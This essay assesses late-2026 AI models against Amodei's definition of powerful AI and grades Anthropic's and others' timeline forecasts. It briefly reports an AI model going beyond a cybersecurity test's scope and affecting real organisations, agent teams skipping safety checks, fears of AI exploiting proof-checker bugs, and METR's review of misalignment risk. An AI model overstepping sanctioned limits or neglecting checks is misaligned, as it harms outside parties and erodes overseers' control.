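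Anthropic updated its public position in the documents for its share offering, telling investors on 2 November that it might soon meet the threshold for AI significantly accelerating research and development, though it hadn't yet found that any current model exceeded it, 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. The company also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding.

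Cotra argued four days later that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR had found that progress was about twice as fast and that AI was probably the main reason it stayed that fast, which appears to satisfy both conditions. The argument is strong on the second condition, which requires only plausibility. It is weaker on the first because METR's baseline was an average over 19 months, not the fastest sustained rate in Anthropic's history. METR also cautioned that the acceleration might be smaller than it looked if the baseline was unusually slow.

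Anthropic soon reached the same conclusion as Cotra. On 10 November it told investors it had determined that "we have met this threshold", as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it was uncertain but that this model didn't meet the threshold. If METR's suspicion about the July models is correct, Anthropic publicly acknowledged crossing the threshold almost four months after it happened.

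## How the models of late 2026 compare with the definition

On the available evidence, none of the best models of December 2026 has all six properties in Amodei's definition of powerful AI. They come closest in mathematics, where they have solved problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve. They fall furthest short on loosely defined work that takes weeks.

| Property | Verdict | Main reason |
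|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Partly met | Clear in mathematics, close in programming, unproven in biology and writing |
| Uses every remote interface better than the best people | Not met | Fails most freelance projects |
| Works alone for days or weeks like a smart employee | Partly met | Needs a clear goal and doesn't always stay within bounds |
| Controls tools and laboratory equipment | Partly met | Operates some equipment remotely |
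| Runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Partly met | Reads and writes fast enough, but the number of copies is unknown |
| Copies work separately or together | Mostly met | Teams get results but take less care than single agents |

Some of the mathematical results came from models that their developers haven't released, while the tests of office work mostly used public ones. Combining the best results of different models makes them look more capable than any one has been shown to be, but the unreleased models might do better at office work than the public ones have. Amodei allowed for powerful AI made of several interacting models, so a system that could call on all of these would be a fair candidate for meeting the definition.

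### The Riemann hypothesis

The first ability on Amodei's list is proving unsolved theorems, and the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous one left. It concerns prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, which are divisible only by one and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, but they do so irregularly, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

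Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are below any number x. For a billion it gives 50,849,235, and the true count is 50,847,534, so the estimate is off by about 1,700. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for any x above 2,657 the error is always smaller than:

√x × ln(x) / 8π

When x is a billion, that limit is about 26,000. Computers can check the error for particular values of x, but only a proof can establish the limit for all of them.

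Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. The function starts as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and extends to almost all complex numbers s. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann proposed that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The further a zero lies from that line, the larger the errors in estimates of the prime count can become.

AI had already proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that these zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edges of the strip where they can lie. Human experts had worked through that proof by October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

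On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler "toy" problem, and he found the corresponding situation in the real one. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For instance, Claude suggested linking a chain of transformations whose length was the square root of the length of the sum being studied, so a sum over a million numbers would need a chain of a thousand. Alpöge expected this step alone to astonish other mathematicians.

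He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Reading them at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years.

Volunteers checked the proof within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they established:

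1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's, which rules out a proof of something subtly easier.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written in different languages, accepted the exported proof.

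The last point needed particular care because AI models had found a number of bugs in Lean's core and in other proof checkers in 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug rather than prove the theorem. Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that no AI agent seemed to have tried this without being asked. Breitner had nevertheless built a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the volunteers used it on Alpöge's code.

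This makes an error in the proof extremely unlikely, but it doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Someone still has to extract that mathematics from the proof before others can learn it.

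Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that AI couldn't have produced the proof alone, and that general AI wouldn't have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months. He is probably right about this proof. But Torres, citing Quanta's coverage, reports that OpenAI released hundreds of other results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Torres gives the number as 377 and Williams as 706. Models evidently don't always need an expert to guide them, though most of these problems were much less famous.

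### Two other results

Computer scientists spent more than 50 years on a much shorter statement, about how many operations it takes to multiply two matrices, or tables of numbers. Matrices are used throughout computing, including inside AI models. The method taught in school takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n matrices, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it repeatedly to blocks of a large matrix cuts the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

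Later researchers got the exponent down to about 2.37. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, since the answer alone contains n² numbers. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in October. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better.

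The November proof is the more surprising of the two, because proving that no faster method exists means ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, while proving that one exists only requires finding it. Outside researchers have re-proved the October result, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean. The practical gain may be small, because methods like this are often faster only for matrices far larger than anyone uses.

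Claude's answer to the invariant subspace problem is five pages long and easier to read than the Riemann proof. The problem is about operators, which are rules that transform a space in a regular way. For example, one operator rotates ordinary space around a vertical axis. Every point on the axis stays on it, and every point on the horizontal plane through the origin stays on that plane, so mathematicians call the axis and the plane invariant subspaces.

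Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector and the whole space. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has none. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument. Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

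Models, then, have met Amodei's standard for proving theorems. But people had posed all three questions long before. A great mathematician also finds new questions that turn out to be worth decades of work, and none of these results tests that ability.

### Programming and writing

The evidence from programming is nearly as strong. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents can complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. This is close to Amodei's requirement of writing difficult software from scratch, but the original program determines what the new one should do, and a team building a new product has to decide that itself. Even the best models score below 50% on Cognition's harder benchmark, which leaves more of the task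 unstated.

Amodei's definition also includes writing extremely good novels, and the case that models meet this part is much weaker. A proof checker can accept or reject millions of attempts at a theorem, but judging a novel takes a reader several hours, and good readers disagree, so developers have much less feedback to train on. Williams raises the broader concern that the intelligence needed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding to practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

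### Two biology results and the virtual biologist

Biology is a better test of this than weddings, because Amodei's hopes for medicine depend on the virtual biologist he described.

Roughly 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. If they all ran the whole time, that adds up to about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person. In early October, nobody knew the system's function yet, and researchers would have to test the enzymes in a laboratory to find out.

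Credit for the discovery is also disputed. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as the Copenhagen team's unpublished work, which the team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

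If Anthropic is right, its agents independently matched the work of a good human laboratory in less than a day. That would be impressive, but it isn't evidence of ability beyond the best biologists. The agents did a large search that people had already narrowed down, if Mestre is right about human guidance.

In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reported that a general-purpose model had designed proteins to bind, or stick, to five target molecules. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Even that rate is useful, because laboratories can test many designs at once. If each design succeeds independently, a laboratory that tests 30 has a 97% chance of finding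 at least one that binds.

Binding is an early step, though. A drug also has to reach the right part of the body, change what its target does and avoid harming the patient. Designing a binder and searching a database are two tasks within a research programme, and Amodei's virtual biologist would run the whole programme.

Jack Clark of Anthropic is more optimistic. In a speech to the International Monetary Fund, which he published as *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he said that the singularity had begun, meaning a period when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. His biological examples were viruses that researchers had used AI to design from scratch, new drug candidates, and drugs already in trials that AI had largely designed. Clark described the first two as the work of researchers using AI, so they support the claim that AI is a powerful tool for biologists. Amodei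 was careful to distinguish such a tool from a virtual biologist.

### Interfaces and laboratory equipment

Models can use a keyboard, a mouse and the internet, and many can work with images and sound. Amodei also required them to do so more skillfully than the most capable people. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are a reasonable test because they need many kinds of software, and in July the best agent still failed more than four-fifths of them. Models are still far from beating the best professionals at most such work, so they don't meet this requirement.

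Amodei set a lower requirement for physical tools, asking only that a model be able to control existing ones through a computer. Clark said in October that AI systems could increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely and without supervision, in fields from biology to materials science. He gave no figures for how often they succeed or how many kinds of machine they can run. A robot that moves liquid between plates already accepts commands from a computer, so a model that can write code can control it. It is harder to notice when something physical has gone wrong, such as the leaking gasket that delayed one laboratory's work by six months. Until someone shows agents handling problems like that, it seems fair to rate this requirement "partly met".

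### Speed and number of copies

Even the models of 2024 read and wrote fast enough. Someone typing 40 words a minute takes 12.5 minutes to type a 500-word page, about 37 times as long as the 20 seconds Amodei estimated for a model.

Agents usually finish whole tasks only several times as fast as people, because they write out long chains of reasoning, run tests, start again after mistakes, and wait for other software. A model that writes 37 times as fast as a person may therefore finish a project only five times as fast.

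Amodei expected clusters of chips to be big enough to run millions of copies of a model by about 2027. Developers generally don't publish how many copies of their best models they can run, but a rough calculation suggests he wasn't far off. A data centre that supplies one gigawatt to its computers has a kilowatt for each of a million copies, which is about as much as one modern AI chip draws. A large model needs a group of chips, but the group can serve many copies at once.

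A developer could probably run a million copies if it gave them most of its chips, but it also needs those chips for customers and for training. More copies help only if there is enough useful work. Two million agents could run Anthropic's enzyme search about 2,100 times at once, but biologists would still have to test whatever the agents found.

### Teams of agents

Copies of a model can easily work on unrelated tasks, because each runs by itself. Agents can also collaborate. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, they shared findings and did much better than two researchers. The enzyme search used a far larger team of agents.

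But teams of agents can be less careful than single agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared the two on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else.

Suppose an agent working alone checks for a certain danger 80% of the time. In a team of four, each agent might check only 20% of the time because it expects the others to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that anyone checks is 59%, so the team is more likely than the lone agent to miss the danger.

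Giving the agents a group chat or having them criticise one another's work didn't reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Both fixes are easy to make, so this weakness may not last long.

Agents that serve different people can also leave the group worse off. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings with shared resources, and groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. An agent that gets the best deal for its own user can leave less for the group, just as a fishing crew that catches more this year can leave fewer fish for everyone next year.

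Amodei asked only that copies work together as people would, and people also leave problems for someone else and overuse shared resources, so neither study shows that models fail his test. The studies are more useful for predicting what a "country of geniuses" would be like, since a habit that slightly weakens a team of four could do much more damage among millions of copies.

### What is still missing

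The biggest gap is in long work without a clearly defined goal. Before the June release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, but it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

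Such mistakes matter more as a project gets longer. Suppose a project depends on 50 decisions and a single bad one ruins it. An agent that gets each decision right 98% of the time will finish only 36% of such projects, while one that is right 99% of the time will finish 61%. Good employees usually notice and reverse their bad decisions, so an agent that learned to do this could become much more useful without making fewer mistakes.

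Open-ended work is also hard to test. A benchmark needs a scoring rule, and whoever writes the rule has already decided what counts as success, so the benchmark leaves out much of the judgement that an open-ended project requires. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks. METR added a few tests of its own, including Sunlight, in which an agent has to do open-ended research and write a report.

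Choosing the goal is even harder for the models. In mathematics and biology, they have mostly answered questions that people gave them, which is consistent with METR's November finding that AI still needed human direction in the most important parts of training.

Amodei also compared powerful AI to a smart employee who asks for clarification when necessary. Mythos 5 didn't meet that standard in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were turned off. A sensible employee who wasn't sure whether a target was part of the exercise would have stopped and asked, but in nine of 43 attempts Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting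 incident* (2026).

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give more general but indirect evidence of the models' limits. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

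Their reasoning implies that the July models were well short of powerful AI, because it depends on the models' limited abilities to prevent a catastrophe, and millions of tireless geniuses would be too capable for that. The review is weaker evidence about exactly where the limits were, because it was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal risk report rather than new tests. It also covered models from before the autumn's mathematical results, so some of the limits that reassured METR in October may already have been out of date.

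## The two-year date, earlier forecasts and their record

Since 2024, Anthropic and its leaders have given dates for when they expect powerful AI. Some of those dates are now close enough to check, which helps in judging how much weight to give the March 2026 prediction.

### Anthropic's dates in order

In October 2024 Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He gave only an earliest date, so almost any later outcome would fit the forecast.

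In March 2025 Anthropic sent the US government recommendations for a national AI plan. In its blog post about them, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The submission gave a less definite date, "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also stated that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Ryan Greenblatt compared the versions in November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, and noted that the blog post credited its forecast to an essay in which Amodei had written nothing so strong. Because Anthropic gave no probability, Greenblatt assumed about 50% for early 2027.

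Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held roughly this view. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI was possibly one to two years away and very likely to arrive within a few.

Anthropic gave no date for powerful AI in its March 2026 announcement, but in an interview about the launch, Clark repeated the earlier forecast of late 2026 or early 2027.

In May, Clark gave a chance of at least 60% that an AI model fully trains its own successor by the end of 2028. This is the only forecast with a probability, and it fits poorly with what he said in March. Powerful AI could presumably train its successor, so if Clark thought powerful AI was likely by early 2027, he should have put the chance of this happening almost two years later well above 60%. The words "at least" leave room for that, and a company might refuse to let a model train its successor even if it could. Still,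 the May figure suggests a slower timetable.

In October, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) described the change as already under way. Clark quoted the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 imagined progress driven by greater-than-human intelligence. Clark cited more modest evidence, namely that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years and that AI was showing the first signs of doing frontier science. He expected science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years" but gave no date or threshold, which makes this the hardest of the statements to check as well as the boldest.

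From March 2025 to March 2026, Anthropic's leaders kept the same date for powerful AI as it came a year closer, though the company dropped the date from its official wording. The common accusation that technology executives promise a breakthrough that is always two years away has some merit in Amodei's case, because in 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI comparable to a well-educated person could be two or three years off. But that was a lower standard than powerful AI.

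### Greenblatt's milestones

If Anthropic's prediction for early 2027 was right, waiting until then to check it would leave no time to prepare. Greenblatt therefore worked out what 2026 should look like if the prediction was on track.

He first defined the target more precisely. Powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research without people, nearly all the remote scientific work at any one company in most fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He would consider the forecast clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

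He took the intermediate steps from AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI at roughly this level arrives in September 2027. He judged that the world in October 2025 had reached only the scenario's June 2025, about four months behind. To reach that level by March 2027, the scenario's remaining 27 months of progress had to happen in 17 months, or about 60% of the time.

The table sets his milestones beside later evidence. The speeds are for research engineers, compared with working without AI.

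| Date | Needed for powerful AI in March 2027 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes day-long tasks | About 1.6 times, with five-hour tasks, by Greenblatt's own estimate |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times; two-week tasks | Estimates for Anthropic of 1.6 to 2.5; no good measure of task length |
| September 2026 | 5 times; tasks of many months | Cotra's rough figure for November is 10, for research labour in general |
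| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | No public evidence that AI can |

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because the schedule ran far ahead of existing trends. On METR's trend, models would reach a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026, whereas on the schedule they would be replacing research engineers by then.

Greenblatt considered whether AI would beat the trend by speeding up its own development. He thought that even engineers who were effectively ten times as fast might make overall progress only about 70% faster. He expected the last few skills needed for full automation to take a while, and thought powerful AI might arrive one to four years after engineering was automated. A breakthrough could shorten these times, but he thought breakthroughs big enough to break the trend came about once a decade.

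He had more sympathy for a simpler argument. Eighteen months earlier, models could barely work as coding agents, and now they were decent ones, so another 18 months might be enough to automate engineering. This made him less certain but didn't change his conclusion.

He forecast that December 2026 would look roughly like what the schedule predicted for March 2026. Engineers would be about 1.75 times as fast, and AI would typically manage tasks nearly a day long.

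### How both sets of expectations did

Progress was faster than Greenblatt himself had forecast. By April, in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he estimated the speed-up for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. He guessed that Anthropic's best internal model matched its engineers on tasks of around five hours. That was close to what he had expected for December, and only a little short of the schedule's March milestone. The shortfall may be even smaller, because he measured the five hours by an engineer who already knew the code, while the milestone assumed one who didn't. A newcomer might well need a whole day for the same task.

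In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he explained his biggest mistake. He had expected time horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. The actual factor seemed to be about 20, and he thought more than 100 was plausible. On such tasks the AI can write its own tests and keep fixing whatever fails, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project.

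Greenblatt tried AI on two software projects that would take people three to 30 years of work. With an hour or two of instructions and some reminders, it did what looked like three to 12 months of work, though the code was poor. On an AI research problem that people had already worked on heavily, it made only a few days' to just over a week's progress, mostly because it was bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%.

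The second half of the year is harder to score because two comparisons with AI 2027 give very different answers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%. Greenblatt's schedule for reaching powerful AI by March 2027 required about 160% of the scenario's pace, so by this comparison AI was moving at less than half the necessary speed.

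METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled suggests the opposite. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario reaches that point about five months before powerful AI. Greenblatt's compressed version shortens those five months to three, which puts the same point in December 2026. So by this one measure, Anthropic was roughly on schedule for March 2027.

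Both results could be right if progress started slowly and then sped up sharply. But the December milestone was about what AI can do by itself, and progress on that is behind schedule. METR found that people still had to direct the most important parts of training.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They now expect that, if nobody deliberately slows down, AI in 2027 will be good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Such AI resembles powerful AI, so even these bullish forecasters mostly expect it after Anthropic's date, though perhaps less than a year after.

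Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks they moved too far. He argues that METR's research on how AI affects AI research can't show whether superhuman AI researchers would quickly become superhuman at everything else, because they might first need data from other fields that takes time to collect. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of Anthropic's speed-up. His first point matters more for judging Anthropic's date, because the definition of powerful AI covers biology and writing as well as programming.

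As of early December 2026, no model is known to meet that definition, so Greenblatt was probably right about early 2027, although he was wrong about how close AI would get.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

In March 2025 Amodei also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. The first deadline passed in September 2025.

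AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the 90% forecast as missed. *2025 in AI predictions* grades it "False in the relevant sense", on the grounds that lines of code are the wrong thing to count. A commenter questioned that reading of Amodei. Greenblatt also thought the forecast hadn't come true. He guessed that Claude was then writing a majority of the code Anthropic committed, and a larger share of single-use scripts.

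If Amodei meant all the code in the world, he was clearly wrong about September 2025, since even his own company was probably below 90%. If he meant only Anthropic's code, his forecast seems to have come true late. Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, and the true figure may have been a good deal higher. Each engineer was merging eight times as much code as before, so if people wrote 20% of it, they were writing 1.6 times as much by hand as they had without AI, which is hard to believe. If they wrote the same amount as before, Claude's share was 87.5%, and if they wrote half as much, it was 94%. So the forecast probably came true inside Anthropic in the first half of 2026, four to nine months late.

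The answer changes again if the measure is useful work. In autumn 2025, when Claude was probably writing most of Anthropic's code, staff reported a speed-up of only 20% to 40%. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarised a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough. Amodei's measure can reach 90% long before programmers become 90% less necessary, which makes his forecast easier to fulfil and less informative when it comes true.

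### Who has forecast AI best?

One company's forecasts are a small sample. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions from several groups. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

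Some forecasts greatly underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Models reached 94% by September.

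Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Greenblatt had expected AI companies to reach about $100 billion by May 2027. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

Other studies mostly support Todd's view of the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected models to reach 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A METR researcher made forecasts for 2026 in January and a month later found the ones about software much too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, 2026).

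But forecasters can do well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for several other benchmarks were also close, though the one for cybersecurity missed by a lot. Forecasters seem to do reasonably well when the recent trend continues and badly when it steepens. Todd gives this as a reason for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one.

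AI Forecast Ledger gives prominent forecasters a much worse score. By August 2026, only one of their five settled predictions had come true. It selects the most attention-grabbing predictions and grades each as a hit or a miss, so a forecast that comes true six months late scores the same as one that never does. Todd's scoring is more useful for planning, because people who heard Amodei's forecast about code and allowed an extra year would have been well prepared.

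Todd's rule implies that things take one to three times as long as company leaders expect. In March 2025, Anthropic expected powerful AI in about two years, which becomes early 2027 to early 2031 under the rule. For the March 2026 prediction, the range is March 2028 to March 2032. Applying a rule for six-month forecasts to two-year ones is a guess, but it is a better starting point than believing the date or ignoring it.

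### Is the March wording too vague to fail?

Anthropic didn't define "dramatic", so its supporters will be able to call something dramatic in 2028 whatever happens. Greenblatt made a similar complaint about the earlier forecast. He gave Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all, but wished they were more precise and included some for the months before the forecast date.

The prediction would fail if models in March 2028 were only slightly better than those of March 2026. It would probably also fail if progress only continued at its earlier pace. The passage opens with the five years since Anthropic began, which suggests that progress in the next two years is meant to be more dramatic than it was in those five.

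That leaves a wide range of outcomes between clear failure and clear success, so the objection holds for most of what could plausibly happen. If the result falls in that range, Anthropic shouldn't get much credit as a forecaster.

### Does a company seeking investors gain from the forecast?

A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that company heads are "outrageously motivated" to give the shortest timelines they can, because investors reward it. The commenter compares listening to them with asking tobacco executives whether tobacco is safe. The comparison is somewhat persuasive for Anthropic, since the company sold $81 billion of shares eight months after the prediction.

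A motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount a forecast, and Todd's scoring suggests by how much. Superforecasters had no such financial motive, and their forecasts were less accurate. Tobacco executives denied what independent researchers had found, whereas METR's independent staff eventually agreed that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

A better version of the objection is that company leaders' good record since 2025 may owe something to luck. The people who founded AI companies were those who expected rapid progress, and the companies that bet on it most heavily now lead the industry. If progress had been slow, other people would be running the industry and would look like the good forecasters. The leaders' record is therefore weaker evidence about the next two years than it appears.

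### Tests for March 2028

Anthropic could still make its prediction checkable by choosing measures and thresholds now. These three would cover most of what it claimed:

- **General capability.** Before the recent acceleration, Anthropic's models gained about 15.5 points a year on its capability index. At that rate two years bring 31 points, and at twice that rate they bring 62. Matching the five years before March 2026 would take about 84 points, so a gain of more than 84 over Claude Opus 4.6 would be a fair reading of "far more dramatic".
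- **Real work.** The best agent completed about 4% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index in March 2026 and 15.8% in July. A reasonable threshold is 50%, with human graders and a budget below what a professional charges.
- **AI research.** An outside group could ask senior staff how much faster everyone would have to work before they would give up AI. In April Redwood Research estimated that an answer of about 5 would correspond to a doubling of overall progress.

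The capability test is weakened by a problem Kinniment and colleagues found, which is that models are getting harder to measure. The index could stop working before the deadline unless outsiders soon write much harder tasks and keep them private.

The forecast for the research test could come from a method that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use for coding in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They subtract 1 from the uplift, so that zero means no help from AI, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. Greenblatt's estimates for engineers rose from 1.4 at the start of 2026 to 1.6 in April, so the remainder grew from 0.4 to 0.6 and was doubling about every five months. If that continued, the uplift would be around 14 in March 2028. Two guesses from one person are very weak evidence, but a company with monthly data could do the same calculation properly. Lifland and his colleagues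 also suggest a more demanding milestone, AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI.

Anthropic should also attach a probability to each test. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A company that exaggerates its confidence therefore tends to score worse.

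Anthropic may have to keep some of its best forecasts secret for now, like those it redacted from METR's assessment. But it could publish cryptographic fingerprints of such forecasts today, as it did for undisclosed security flaws in April, and release the text in March 2028, when the forecasts would be of little use to a competitor.
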